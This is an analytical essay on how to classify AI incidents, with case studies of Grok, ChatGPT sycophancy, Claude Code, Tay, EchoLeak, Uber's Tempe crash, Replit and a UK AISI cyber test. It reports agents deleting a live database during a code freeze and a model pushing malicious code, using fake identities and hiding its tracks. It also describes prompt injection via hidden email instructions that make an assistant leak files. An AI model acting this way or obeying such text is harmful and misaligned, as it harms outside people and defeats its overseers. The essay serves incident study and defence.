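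Suppose that xAI's explanation is correct and complete. Whether the incident was a bug or a misspecification still depends on what the coder counts as the system. If the system is the whole bot, the instructions are one of its parts. ψ includes the requirement to run on the current instructions, and an update violated that requirement by accident, so the incident was a bug. If the system is the language model alone, the instructions are its specification. The model roughly followed them and the result was abhorrent, so the incident was a misspecification.

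Both labels, bug and misspecification, seem justified here, even from the wider point of view. A software error made the retired instructions active, and their wording led Grok to praise Hitler. If the instructions had been out of date but harmless, the same error might only have made Grok a little more talkative.

But xAI's was not the only explanation on offer that week.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Label if correct |
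|---|---|---|
| An update revived retired instructions | xAI | Bug, plus a misspecification in the retired text |
| Current instructions encouraged politically incorrect claims | Suggested by press reports | Misspecification |
| Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate | Elon Musk, who runs xAI, on 9 July | Misspecification, or an attack if the users counted as unauthorized |
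| Too much "garbage" in the underlying model | Musk, on 12 July | Probably misspecification, through the choice of training data |

Some evidence suggests that the current instructions were to blame. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that on 6 July xAI published a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Public logs show that xAI removed this line on the night of 8 July, after the offensive posts. The removal suggests that xAI suspected the line was a cause, although a company in a scandal might well delete anything that looked bad. xAI did not include the line among the causes it later named.

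Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* includes a remark by Musk about the underlying model that is harder to reconcile with xAI's account. Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, while xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the language model. Both could be partly right, since a model trained on different data might have been merely rude in response to the same three lines. On the available evidence, "bug and misspecification" is a better label than either word alone, though the evidence for a bug comes mostly from xAI.

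### The case for keeping the distinction

Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, and two of them clearly show why the distinction between bugs and misspecifications is useful.

On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to save customers money when they returned to a session after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic needed over a week to find the error, but nobody had to debate what the correct behaviour was, because the design specified clearing the reasoning only once.

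The other change was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium, because at high the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium gave slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits, and the same apparently happened after release. Users disliked the change. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". It had to learn from users how much delay they would accept for better answers.

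Developers can fix a bug by making the system meet a standard that already exists, but to fix a misspecification, someone has to set a new standard. The two also have to be found in different ways. Anthropic later gave its newer model, Opus 4.7, the faulty code from March and the related code, and the model found the caching error. Code review could not have revealed that people would prefer slower, better answers, because the code for the new default was correct.

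*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) extends this argument to trained models. It considers examples from healthcare and self-driving cars where some requirements are known in advance, and points out that models with very good average accuracy often violate such requirements. If a developer has written down that a car must never do something, and the trained model does it in conditions the developer foresaw, "bug" is an accurate description even though no line of code is wrong.

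The remaining cause in the 2026 postmortem is harder to classify. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but scores later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The instruction was a bad specification for the model, but it could also count as a bug in the product, because it broke the requirement Anthropic had been testing for, which was to shorten answers without making them worse. The Grok case was ambiguous in the same way, although here nobody had revived anything by accident.

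### Standards that arrive after release

The case against the distinction starts with the lack of an exact standard for most of what a trained model does. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), a paper about combining machine-learning models, notes that programmers treat any departure from a specification as a bug, whereas people who train models expect some wrong answers and judge a model by how well it fits the problem overall. For many tasks, people can't agree on whether a given answer is correct.

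Some writers conclude that bugs in a model's behaviour do not exist. *Quality Assurance*, a set of course notes, treats evaluating a model's quality as validation, because nobody can establish correctness without a specification. Others define bugs so broadly that the term also covers the other categories. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) defines a bug as any imperfection that makes a model's output differ from the reference output. One of its examples is training data that no longer resemble the inputs the model receives. In the 2015 terms, that mismatch is a false φ. Two engineers who each followed one of these texts could therefore agree on every fact in a postmortem and still label the incident differently.

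Developers also learn what to require partly by releasing a product. OpenAI found that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A week after the Grok scandal, xAI reported two faults in its next model, Grok 4 (Willison, 2025, *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*). Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke. It also looked up what xAI or Musk had said on a subject when asked for its own opinion. It seems unlikely that anyone had written a requirement about surnames before this happened.

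But a general requirement to answer truthfully would have covered the surname, which is the most serious problem for the distinction. Coders can call almost any bad answer a bug if they read the requirements broadly ("be truthful and helpful"), or a misspecification if they accept only narrow ones ("never take a surname from a web search"). Both readings fit the definitions, because Russell and colleagues did not specify how detailed ψ has to be.

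A partial remedy is to count a requirement only if it was specific enough for a tester to check before the incident. "Clear the old reasoning once" passes easily. So does the rule against sycophancy, since OpenAI could build tests for it within days or weeks of the rollback. A general commitment to truth and helpfulness is too vague to pass. By this standard, the argument from late discovery does not fit the OpenAI case very well either. The company had known for a while that sycophancy was undesirable and had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o, but it had no measurement of sycophancy that could stop a release.

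The remedy would leave many disputed cases, though nobody knows how many. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* offers indirect evidence. It surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about the traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative when drafting a legal case. It then used a language model to assess, from news reports of workplace incidents, whether the system had shown a trait the workers did not want and whether the incident would have happened without it. This analysis linked 179 of 214 incidents, or about 83%, to an unwanted trait.

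Those incidents involved 378 uses of AI for a task in which the system had an unwanted trait. In 293 of them, the surveyed developers, unlike the workers, preferred the trait that did the harm. These resemble misspecifications, because the system behaved as its designers would have wanted. In the other 85, developers and workers wanted the same thing and the system did something else, which looks more like a bug. These counts call for caution because the surveyed developers had not necessarily built any of the systems involved, and the language model had to infer both the traits and their effects from news stories. A system may also depart from what its developers wanted because a manager overruled them, not because it has a bug.

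### Companies that diagnose themselves

Each of these postmortems comes from the company responsible, which may prefer the label that embarrasses it least. That label is often "bug", because it suggests an accident that is now over, while "misspecification" suggests that the company wanted the wrong thing or didn't understand its own product.

Anthropic had a particular reason to prefer the bug explanation in 2025, because quietly serving worse answers to save money would have been a deliberate choice and far more damaging. Its postmortem denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and blamed "infrastructure bugs alone". Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log it kept during the incident, had made a similar denial on 9 September, before the investigation was complete. But the postmortem describes the faults in enough technical detail, including code samples,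 for specialists to check parts of it. Anthropic was also working with the compiler's developers on a fix, so people outside the company could know whether the compiler fault was real.

Anthropic's 2026 postmortem is some evidence that companies will admit to more than bugs. It describes how Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort even though tests had shown slightly worse answers. Yet in the same post, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. The two statements are compatible, because the model itself had not changed, Anthropic had announced the new default, and anyone could switch back. A customer who never noticed the setting might still call the change an intentional degradation.

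OpenAI accepted blame for a bad decision, which makes its account more credible in one respect. It also wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but a later New York Times investigation differs from this account. In Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone then tried HH and found it too sycophantic, but management approved the release anyway.

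The incident would be a misspecification in both accounts, but of a different kind in each. In OpenAI's account, the company mistook approval for benefit because it had no measurement that could tell them apart. In the newspaper's account, people inside the company had noticed the difference, but those in charge gave more weight to how often users came back. A new sycophancy test would address the first problem but do much less for the second, since the company would already have had a warning and set it aside.

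xAI's account needs the most outside support. Blaming retired code protected the language model just as the company was launching a successor, and it also protected the current instructions, which xAI had rewritten after Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of the "legacy media". xAI had blamed individuals for earlier incidents. In February 2025, one of its engineers attributed an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk to an employee who had not absorbed the company's culture. In May, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. Each explanation may be true, but all of them place the fault outside the company's considered decisions.

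People who classify incidents can't investigate these companies themselves, but they can record who stated each cause and whether anyone else could check it. For Grok, the most useful check is the public log of its instructions, which xAI began publishing only after the incident in May. Without that log, nobody outside the company could have seen that xAI removed an instruction then in use on the night it switched Grok off.

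## When does an incident count as an attack?

If users manipulated Grok into praising Hitler, as Elon Musk suggested, someone classifying the incident might call it an attack. Russell and colleagues define an attack as intentional manipulation of the system by an unauthorized party. These conditions are easy to check when a hacker breaks into a server, but harder to check for a system like Grok, which anyone with an account can influence by writing to it.

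### Intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of intentional failure and six kinds of unintentional failure. In one example of an intentional failure, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image, which changes a model's prediction from normal to abnormal. In one kind of unintentional failure, a model cannot cope with noisy images. An attacker and a faulty scanner could therefore produce the same image and the same wrong diagnosis, and the incident would count as an attack only if someone intended to cause the error.

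Incident records often lack evidence of intent. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for details such as an attacker's intent, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found that annotators fill them in inconsistently. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard for foreseeable harm somewhere in the middle. When she cannot tell whether a developer or operator meant to do harm, she assumes they did not. An annotator who applied the same rule to outsiders would probably miss some attacks, since a careful attacker may try to make the result look like an ordinary error.

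The 2015 wording requires that someone intended the manipulation, but not that they intended harm. This matters because, as Hoffmann reports, most attacks in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments that hurt nobody. In one, researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. This test counts as an attack if the researchers acted on their own initiative, but not if Tesla had hired them to look for flaws, because they would then have been authorized.

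### Manipulation and misuse

If a fraudster clones an executive's voice and persuades an employee to transfer money, the fraudster has manipulated the employee but not the voice software, so this is misuse without any failure of the system. In a similar real case that Hoffmann cites, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers backed by North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other secrets).

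*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) makes much the same distinction. McGregor, who directs the nonprofit that runs the AI Incident Database, defines security incidents as those in which the AI system is the target. Misuse covers other intentional harm.

This line is harder to draw when a user has to trick a model into helping, which is known as jailbreaking. Hoffmann counts jailbreaks as attacks. McGregor's rule is that "misuse maps to security in the presence of guardrails". Under this rule, it is a security incident if somebody gets a company's hosted model to fulfil a request it is not supposed to fulfil.

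The rule is workable, but it makes the category depend on the developer's choices. If two people make the same fake video of a politician, one using a generator without filters and the other tricking a generator that has them, only the second video involves an attack. If every developer added filters next year, the share of incidents classified as attacks could rise even if people went on making the same videos. The label would still be useful to developers for identifying failed filters, but the increase would not mean that people had become more hostile.

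Many harmful requests also work without tricking the model. A criminal can often just ask for a polite message about an unpaid invoice. Hoffmann points out that models lack the context to recognize malicious intent, so a filter strict enough to block phishing emails will probably block legitimate ones too.

Another of Hoffmann's examples shows that an incident's classification can depend heavily on what counts as manipulation. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". No such product exists, so Google's image search had no other matching pictures and put the ovens at the top when people searched for the phrase. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse because the groups exploited the way the search algorithm normally works.

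But a jailbreak also exploits the way a model normally works, since the user only types text into it. "Attack" seems to fit the search results better. The groups supplied false labels to change what the algorithm showed other people, whereas the fraudster with the cloned voice did not need to change the software's behaviour.

Researchers can also leave these borderline cases out. Kumar and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that only produce text, unless a concrete security or safety control failed. Two collections could therefore report different shares of attacks simply because they treat jailbreaks differently.

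### Authorization and Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for 18-to-24-year-olds that was supposed to talk like a teenager. It was soon denying the Holocaust on Twitter, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to a BBC report in the AI Incident Database. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that Tay trained on some of its past conversations, so hostile users could influence what it later said to others.

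The users manipulated Tay on purpose, but it is not clear that they lacked authorization. They needed only a Twitter account, and they sent Tay messages as everybody else did. Siva Kumar and colleagues find no violation of technological access and describe the attacker as "authorized". They still list Tay among the intentional failures, and McGregor uses it as an example of a security incident.

Tay is not an exception. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, seven of their 11 kinds of attack do not violate traditional notions of access or authorization. These include wearing special glasses to fool a face-recognition system and sending a model carefully chosen queries to copy it. If "unauthorized" means getting past an access control, none of the seven would be an attack in the 2015 sense. The remaining four involve malicious suppliers, models tampered with during download, hidden backdoors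 and conventional software exploits.

American law is also unclear about when tricking an AI system counts as hacking. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues examine how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, applies to people who trick AI systems. According to Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age*, it is unclear whether a sticker that fools an AI system is a "transmission", or whether playing a sound into its microphone is "unauthorized access". Computer scientists whom Quartz had interviewed were reluctant to call such tricks hacking, because the tricks often don't require breaking through any defence in the code. Calo said that whenever the team tried to put the tricks in one category, there were arguments on both sides.

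On a broader reading, authorization applies to particular actions. Microsoft allowed Twitter users to talk to Tay, but not to teach it to deny the Holocaust. This reading keeps all 11 kinds of attack in the category and is probably more useful for AI systems, because so many of them accept input from the public. However, coders need to know what the operator permitted.

With Tay, it is unclear even whether users had the operator's permission to change the chatbot's behaviour. Microsoft had built Tay to learn from its users, so in a sense it had invited them to do this. It had apparently assumed that what they taught Tay would be mostly harmless. That assumption about Tay's environment was false, which makes the incident a misspecification as well as an attack. The same could be true of Grok. One of its retired instructions told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so the instruction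 itself let users who posted something hateful influence its replies.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is more clearly an attack. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months studying how Copilot worked and found the flaw in January 2025. An attacker could send a harmless-looking email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email, it would follow the instructions, collect sensitive information from the recipient's files and hide where the instructions had come from. The recipient did not have to click on anything, although Kumar and colleagues note that Copilot retrieved the email only while the recipient was using the assistant.

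Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May, and had finished the fix by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June. It said no customers had been affected. Kumar and colleagues therefore record EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability without realized harm, even though the title of the paper they cite calls it a "real-world exploit". Under the AI Incident Database's rules, EchoLeak would probably count as an issue, not an incident. It is still a good test of how to classify an incident in which somebody did send such an email.

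The incident would meet all three conditions. The sender would intend to manipulate Copilot and would have no right to the recipient's files. The access would be unauthorized even if that means getting past an access control, because the email defeats protections meant to keep each user's files private. Judged by its trigger, the incident would be a security failure.

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, traced its origin to how agents are designed. He told Goldman that "the basic design flaw" was that agents process trusted and untrusted data together, and he compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads. David C makes a similar point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In this account, prompt injection arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted text and then act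 as if the model kept the two apart. The model does not keep them apart, so the developers have relied on a false assumption, which is a validity failure that exists before any attack.

A coder could object that EchoLeak was a bug, but a bug would explain only part of the incident. According to Gruss, Microsoft had tried to block this kind of attack at several points, so it had not simply assumed that all emails were safe. If its specification required a filter to stop emails like this one, the filter had a bug, though outsiders can't check this. A faulty filter would explain why this email got through, but Copilot needed a filter because of its design.

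Similar attacks on other companies' products also suggest that the design is at fault. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison expects the problem whenever a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written and can send data out. A dozen companies are more likely to have chosen the same design than to have independently made the same coding mistake.

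### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection, and explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field, such as the one for a customer's name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the program's command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

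Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. A recruiter's system might give a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives that sentence in the same stream of tokens as the recruiter's instruction and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to give priority to the recruiter, but neither method creates a firm boundary. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

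The advice is therefore to limit what a deceived model can do. Under one simple rule, which David C takes from an online discussion, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email then could not open the company's internal files. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model might be the wrong tool for it.

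Gruss was somewhat more hopeful in the interview with Goldman, mentioning research on helping models distinguish instructions from data. Aim also offers its clients interim protections, so it has a commercial interest in the problem being serious and manageable. If David C is right, though, developers who give a model access to private files and strangers' emails now have reason to expect an attack. Future incidents of this kind would be attacks that exploit an assumption the developers should have known was false.

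### Expert rankings and incident records

Security experts consider prompt injection the most important risk to applications built on language models, but it ranks much lower in incident data. OWASP, the software security nonprofit, published a new list of the ten main risks in August 2026. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead that project, compared the expert ranking behind the list with one based on the 6,639 records that language models had labelled for them. The two rankings differed most on five of the 20 candidate risks.

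| Risk | Experts' rank (plausible range) | Rank from incident data (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Planting false information in an agent's long-term memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploiting the interface that connects an agent to its tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Using a language model as a weapon | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

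The two rankings agreed only weakly overall, with a weighted κ of 0.20 for the 17 risks that Lambros and Wilson could compare. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no more than they would by chance, or they may agree moderately. Prompt injection's rank of 12 is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with any rank from fourth to eighteenth.

Of the five risks on which the rankings disagree, experts ranked three higher than they rank in the incident data, and all three involve attacks on AI systems. The other two, misinformation and the use of AI as a weapon, rank higher in the incident data. In those two, the system is often working as intended or producing false statements. Part of the gap may therefore come from where people draw the line between attack and misuse. Someone looking for weaknesses in a system will give little weight to deepfakes, even though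 they appear very often in counts of harm.

Another difference is that the experts, about 29 practitioners, scored each risk by its importance, which includes how much damage it could do as well as how often it occurs. They might reasonably have put a rare but severe risk first even if they had known about every incident. Lambros and Wilson add that the respondents may have been influenced by what they had read recently and by the previous year's list, which also had prompt injection at the top. Both would tend to raise prompt injection's rank.

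Several features of the incident data could lower it. Of the 6,639 records, 6,297 come from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC Repository. Most of the "incidents" are therefore flaws that somebody found in a product, whether or not anyone had exploited them. A flaw usually gets one entry however many people use the product. EchoLeak, a flaw in one of the most widely used AI assistants, has an entry in one of these databases, whose identifier Willison gives. It would count the same there as a flaw in an obscure program.

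Labelling could have a similar effect, because each record got only one label. A coder could label EchoLeak as prompt injection, which was the method, or as disclosure of sensitive information, which was the result. Lambros and Wilson found that their labelling process put too many records into a few categories, including disclosure. They corrected for such errors statistically, but the correction relies on one person's judgments of 1,200 records and cannot settle cases that fit two categories equally well.

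The high rank for AI as a weapon also looks doubtful because many of its 863 records may be mislabeled. Lambros and Wilson attribute the count mostly to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But at most 342 of the records can come from AIAAIC, so at least 521 must come from the vulnerability databases. Those databases mainly contain technical advisories and notes on software fixes, so finding hundreds of deepfakes there would be surprising.

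Lambros and Wilson attribute the low rank of prompt injection to companies defending their systems against it, so that fewer successful attacks become public. If so, the low count partly reflects defences that the experts' concern has encouraged, and cutting those defences because incidents are rare would be a mistake. Nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to defences and how much to selection, so the comparison does not show whether the experts are right about prompt injection.

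### The trigger and the defect

The best argument for a separate attack category is that attackers adapt. Suppose an assistant has read three million emails without leaking any data. If future emails resemble the past ones, its operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million will cause a leak. But an attacker can try hundreds of versions of an email until one works and then send it to every customer, so the assistant's clean record is very weak evidence against a deliberate leak.

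Attackers can also respond to a repair. David C warns against relying on filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are endless ways to reword an attack. An attacker who meets a new filter may look for a way around it, whereas a floor does not change in response to improvements in a robot vacuum cleaner. A coder who recorded only the false assumption behind EchoLeak would leave out that an attacker may adapt to the fix.

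The main reply is that an attack usually needs an existing flaw, so "attack" describes what triggered an incident and leaves out what was wrong with the system. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) supports this view. It argues that the 11 kinds of intentional failure listed by Siva Kumar and colleagues are best understood as candidates for a public catalogue of software weaknesses, which are general kinds of things that can go wrong when people design, build or use machine learning. Calo and colleagues similarly conclude that a designer who fails to anticipate tricks is as irresponsible as one who neglects security in general.

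In most of the cases here, the system had a weakness that someone could have described before anybody exploited it. Tay learned from strangers, Google's image search relied on the words next to a picture, and Copilot processed instructions and emails together. The databases also contain many incidents without an adversary, and some of these may involve the same weaknesses. For example, a chatbot that learns from its users could pick up offensive language from people who were only joking.

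But taken too far, the reply would make every attack a misspecification as well, and the second label would add no information. If someone steals an administrator's password and changes a chatbot's instructions, for example, a coder could say that the designers wrongly assumed nobody would steal the password. The earlier requirement for validity failures helps here, because a coder must name the specific assumption and cite evidence that the designers relied on it. For EchoLeak, the assumption is that Copilot and its filters could keep a stranger's text from acting as an instruction, and Microsoft relied on it when it gave Copilot access to both emails and private files. For the stolen password, there may be no such assumption to name, and "attack" is then a sufficient label.

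## Is loss of control a cause of incidents or a failure to stop them?

Russell and colleagues sum up the control problem as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The first half assumes that something is already wrong with the system, and only the second half is about control. Read literally, the question implies that loss of control never happens without an earlier problem for people to correct. That problem could be a bug, a misspecification or, if one stretches "built wrong" a little, an attack that exploited a weakness.

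Asking why control failed leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is working perfectly, and its owner presses the off switch because a baby has fallen asleep nearby, but the machine carries on. The switch must have failed for some reason, even though the incident may look like a pure loss of control. If a programming error makes the machine ignore the switch, the cause is a bug. If its makers assumed that nobody would want to stop it halfway through a room, the cause is a misspecification, and if a neighbour disabled the switch over the internet, the cause is an attack.

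If this reasoning is right, "loss of control" describes how an incident continued, not how it began, and every loss-of-control incident also belongs to another category. This is hard to test on real cases because people use the term for three different situations: poor human supervision of a system, the lack of a working way to stop it, and the system acting against attempts to correct it.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

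On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

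| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognized an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

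The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. It never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to soften the impact.

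The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

| Factor | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | Misspecification | The assumption was false, and Uber even trained its operators to handle such pedestrians |
| The software discarded an object's history when it reclassified it | Misspecification | The design worked this way |
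| The software delayed braking and did not brake hard to soften a crash | Misspecification | The design assumed that an attentive operator would step in |
| Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking | Misspecification | The design removed a backup without fully replacing it |
| The operator was watching her phone | Poor supervision | She had working controls |
| Uber removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed video of the remaining one | Poor supervision | Managers had the means to notice inattention |
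| The woman crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona oversaw testing weakly | None of the four | Neither was a failure of the system or of Uber's control over it |

None of these factors is clearly a bug. The driving system reported no faults during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed. Someone classifying the incident might call the discarded history a bug if Uber had required accurate predictions of pedestrians' paths, but the NTSB treats it as a design limitation.

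Whether the crash was also a loss of control depends on which moment one considers. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and an attentive driver would probably have seen the woman from there. Stopping required about 2.1 seconds of full braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator could have switched off the automated system immediately by braking, accelerating or steering.

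By this measure, the crash was a case of poor supervision rather than loss of control, because somebody could have stopped the car and did not. However, the car's own alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. A coder who measured the time available from the alert would call the crash a loss of control. It seems fairer to measure from when the woman came into view, because the operator's job was to watch the road rather than wait for an alarm.

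Even so, the operator's control may have been weaker than it looked. The NTSB cites research showing that people often fail to notice when an automated system goes wrong, especially if it rarely does. It concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". If few people can watch a mostly reliable car for hours, the test programme relied on a false assumption, and the poor supervision is partly a misspecification of the whole programme.

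The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with the woman's crossing of the road and weak oversight by Arizona. It could not determine whether the woman had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

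So the official cause is a failure to stop the car. Somebody had to stop it because the software could not predict the woman's path, but the statement of cause includes that problem only indirectly, under risk assessment. The NTSB does not assign blame, and its choice is reasonable for an experimental car that everyone expected to make mistakes. But a coder who copied "failure to monitor" into a single field would leave out every misspecification in the table.

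### Replit's code freeze

Uber's operator had a brake pedal that worked whatever the software did. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, the customer may have had no comparable way to stop it. Kumar and colleagues report that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

A code freeze that consists only of an instruction works only as long as the agent follows instructions, and the customer needs protection from an agent that ignores them. Such a freeze is like a "do not enter" sign rather than a locked door. If the customer had no other safeguard, it is more accurate to say that they never had control than that they lost it.

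The bug and misspecification labels still apply. Whether there was also a loss of control depends on facts such as how long the deletion took and whether the customer was watching. It also depends on what "fix" means in the 2015 question, because a backup cannot stop a deletion but may let the customer reverse one before it does much damage.

Kumar and colleagues use the deletion as an example of real harm but offer no specific diagnosis. They describe agent failures in general as combinations of a model's behaviour with its credentials, its tools, untrusted content and the authority people have given it. Their summary mentions no attempt to stop the agent once it had started, so it isn't evidence about whether the agent would have resisted.

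### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, did have a working way to stop its agents. In July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them internet access and disabled the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

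In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

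AISI called this a security incident, but Mythos 5 was the attacker and no unauthorized party had manipulated it, so the incident was not a security failure of the model in the 2015 sense.

The conduct began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. No agent had tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI therefore had control in the narrow sense that it could stop the agents once it knew there was a problem. Its supervision was worse, because it relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked.

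AISI named several contributing factors, and most of them fit the four-way split:

- In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. This was a bug in the test.
- AISI had not expected agents to use the internet against real people. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This was a false assumption, and so a misspecification.
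- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling. This was also a misspecification.
- The model pursued its goal persistently, and deception emerged as a by-product. This was a bug or a misspecification in the model, depending on which of Anthropic's requirements a coder uses as the standard.

People disagree about how much the set-up explains the attacks. Willison found them "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided internet access and disabled the filters. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. But it points out that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain it.

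In its first report, AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Some models from other companies gave similar results. These findings make it hard to treat the incident as an innocent misunderstanding, although they come from replications and cannot prove what happened in the original run.

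Anthropic examined the same incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the conduct severe. Newer models behaved better in the replications, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested.

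### A diagnosis that changed

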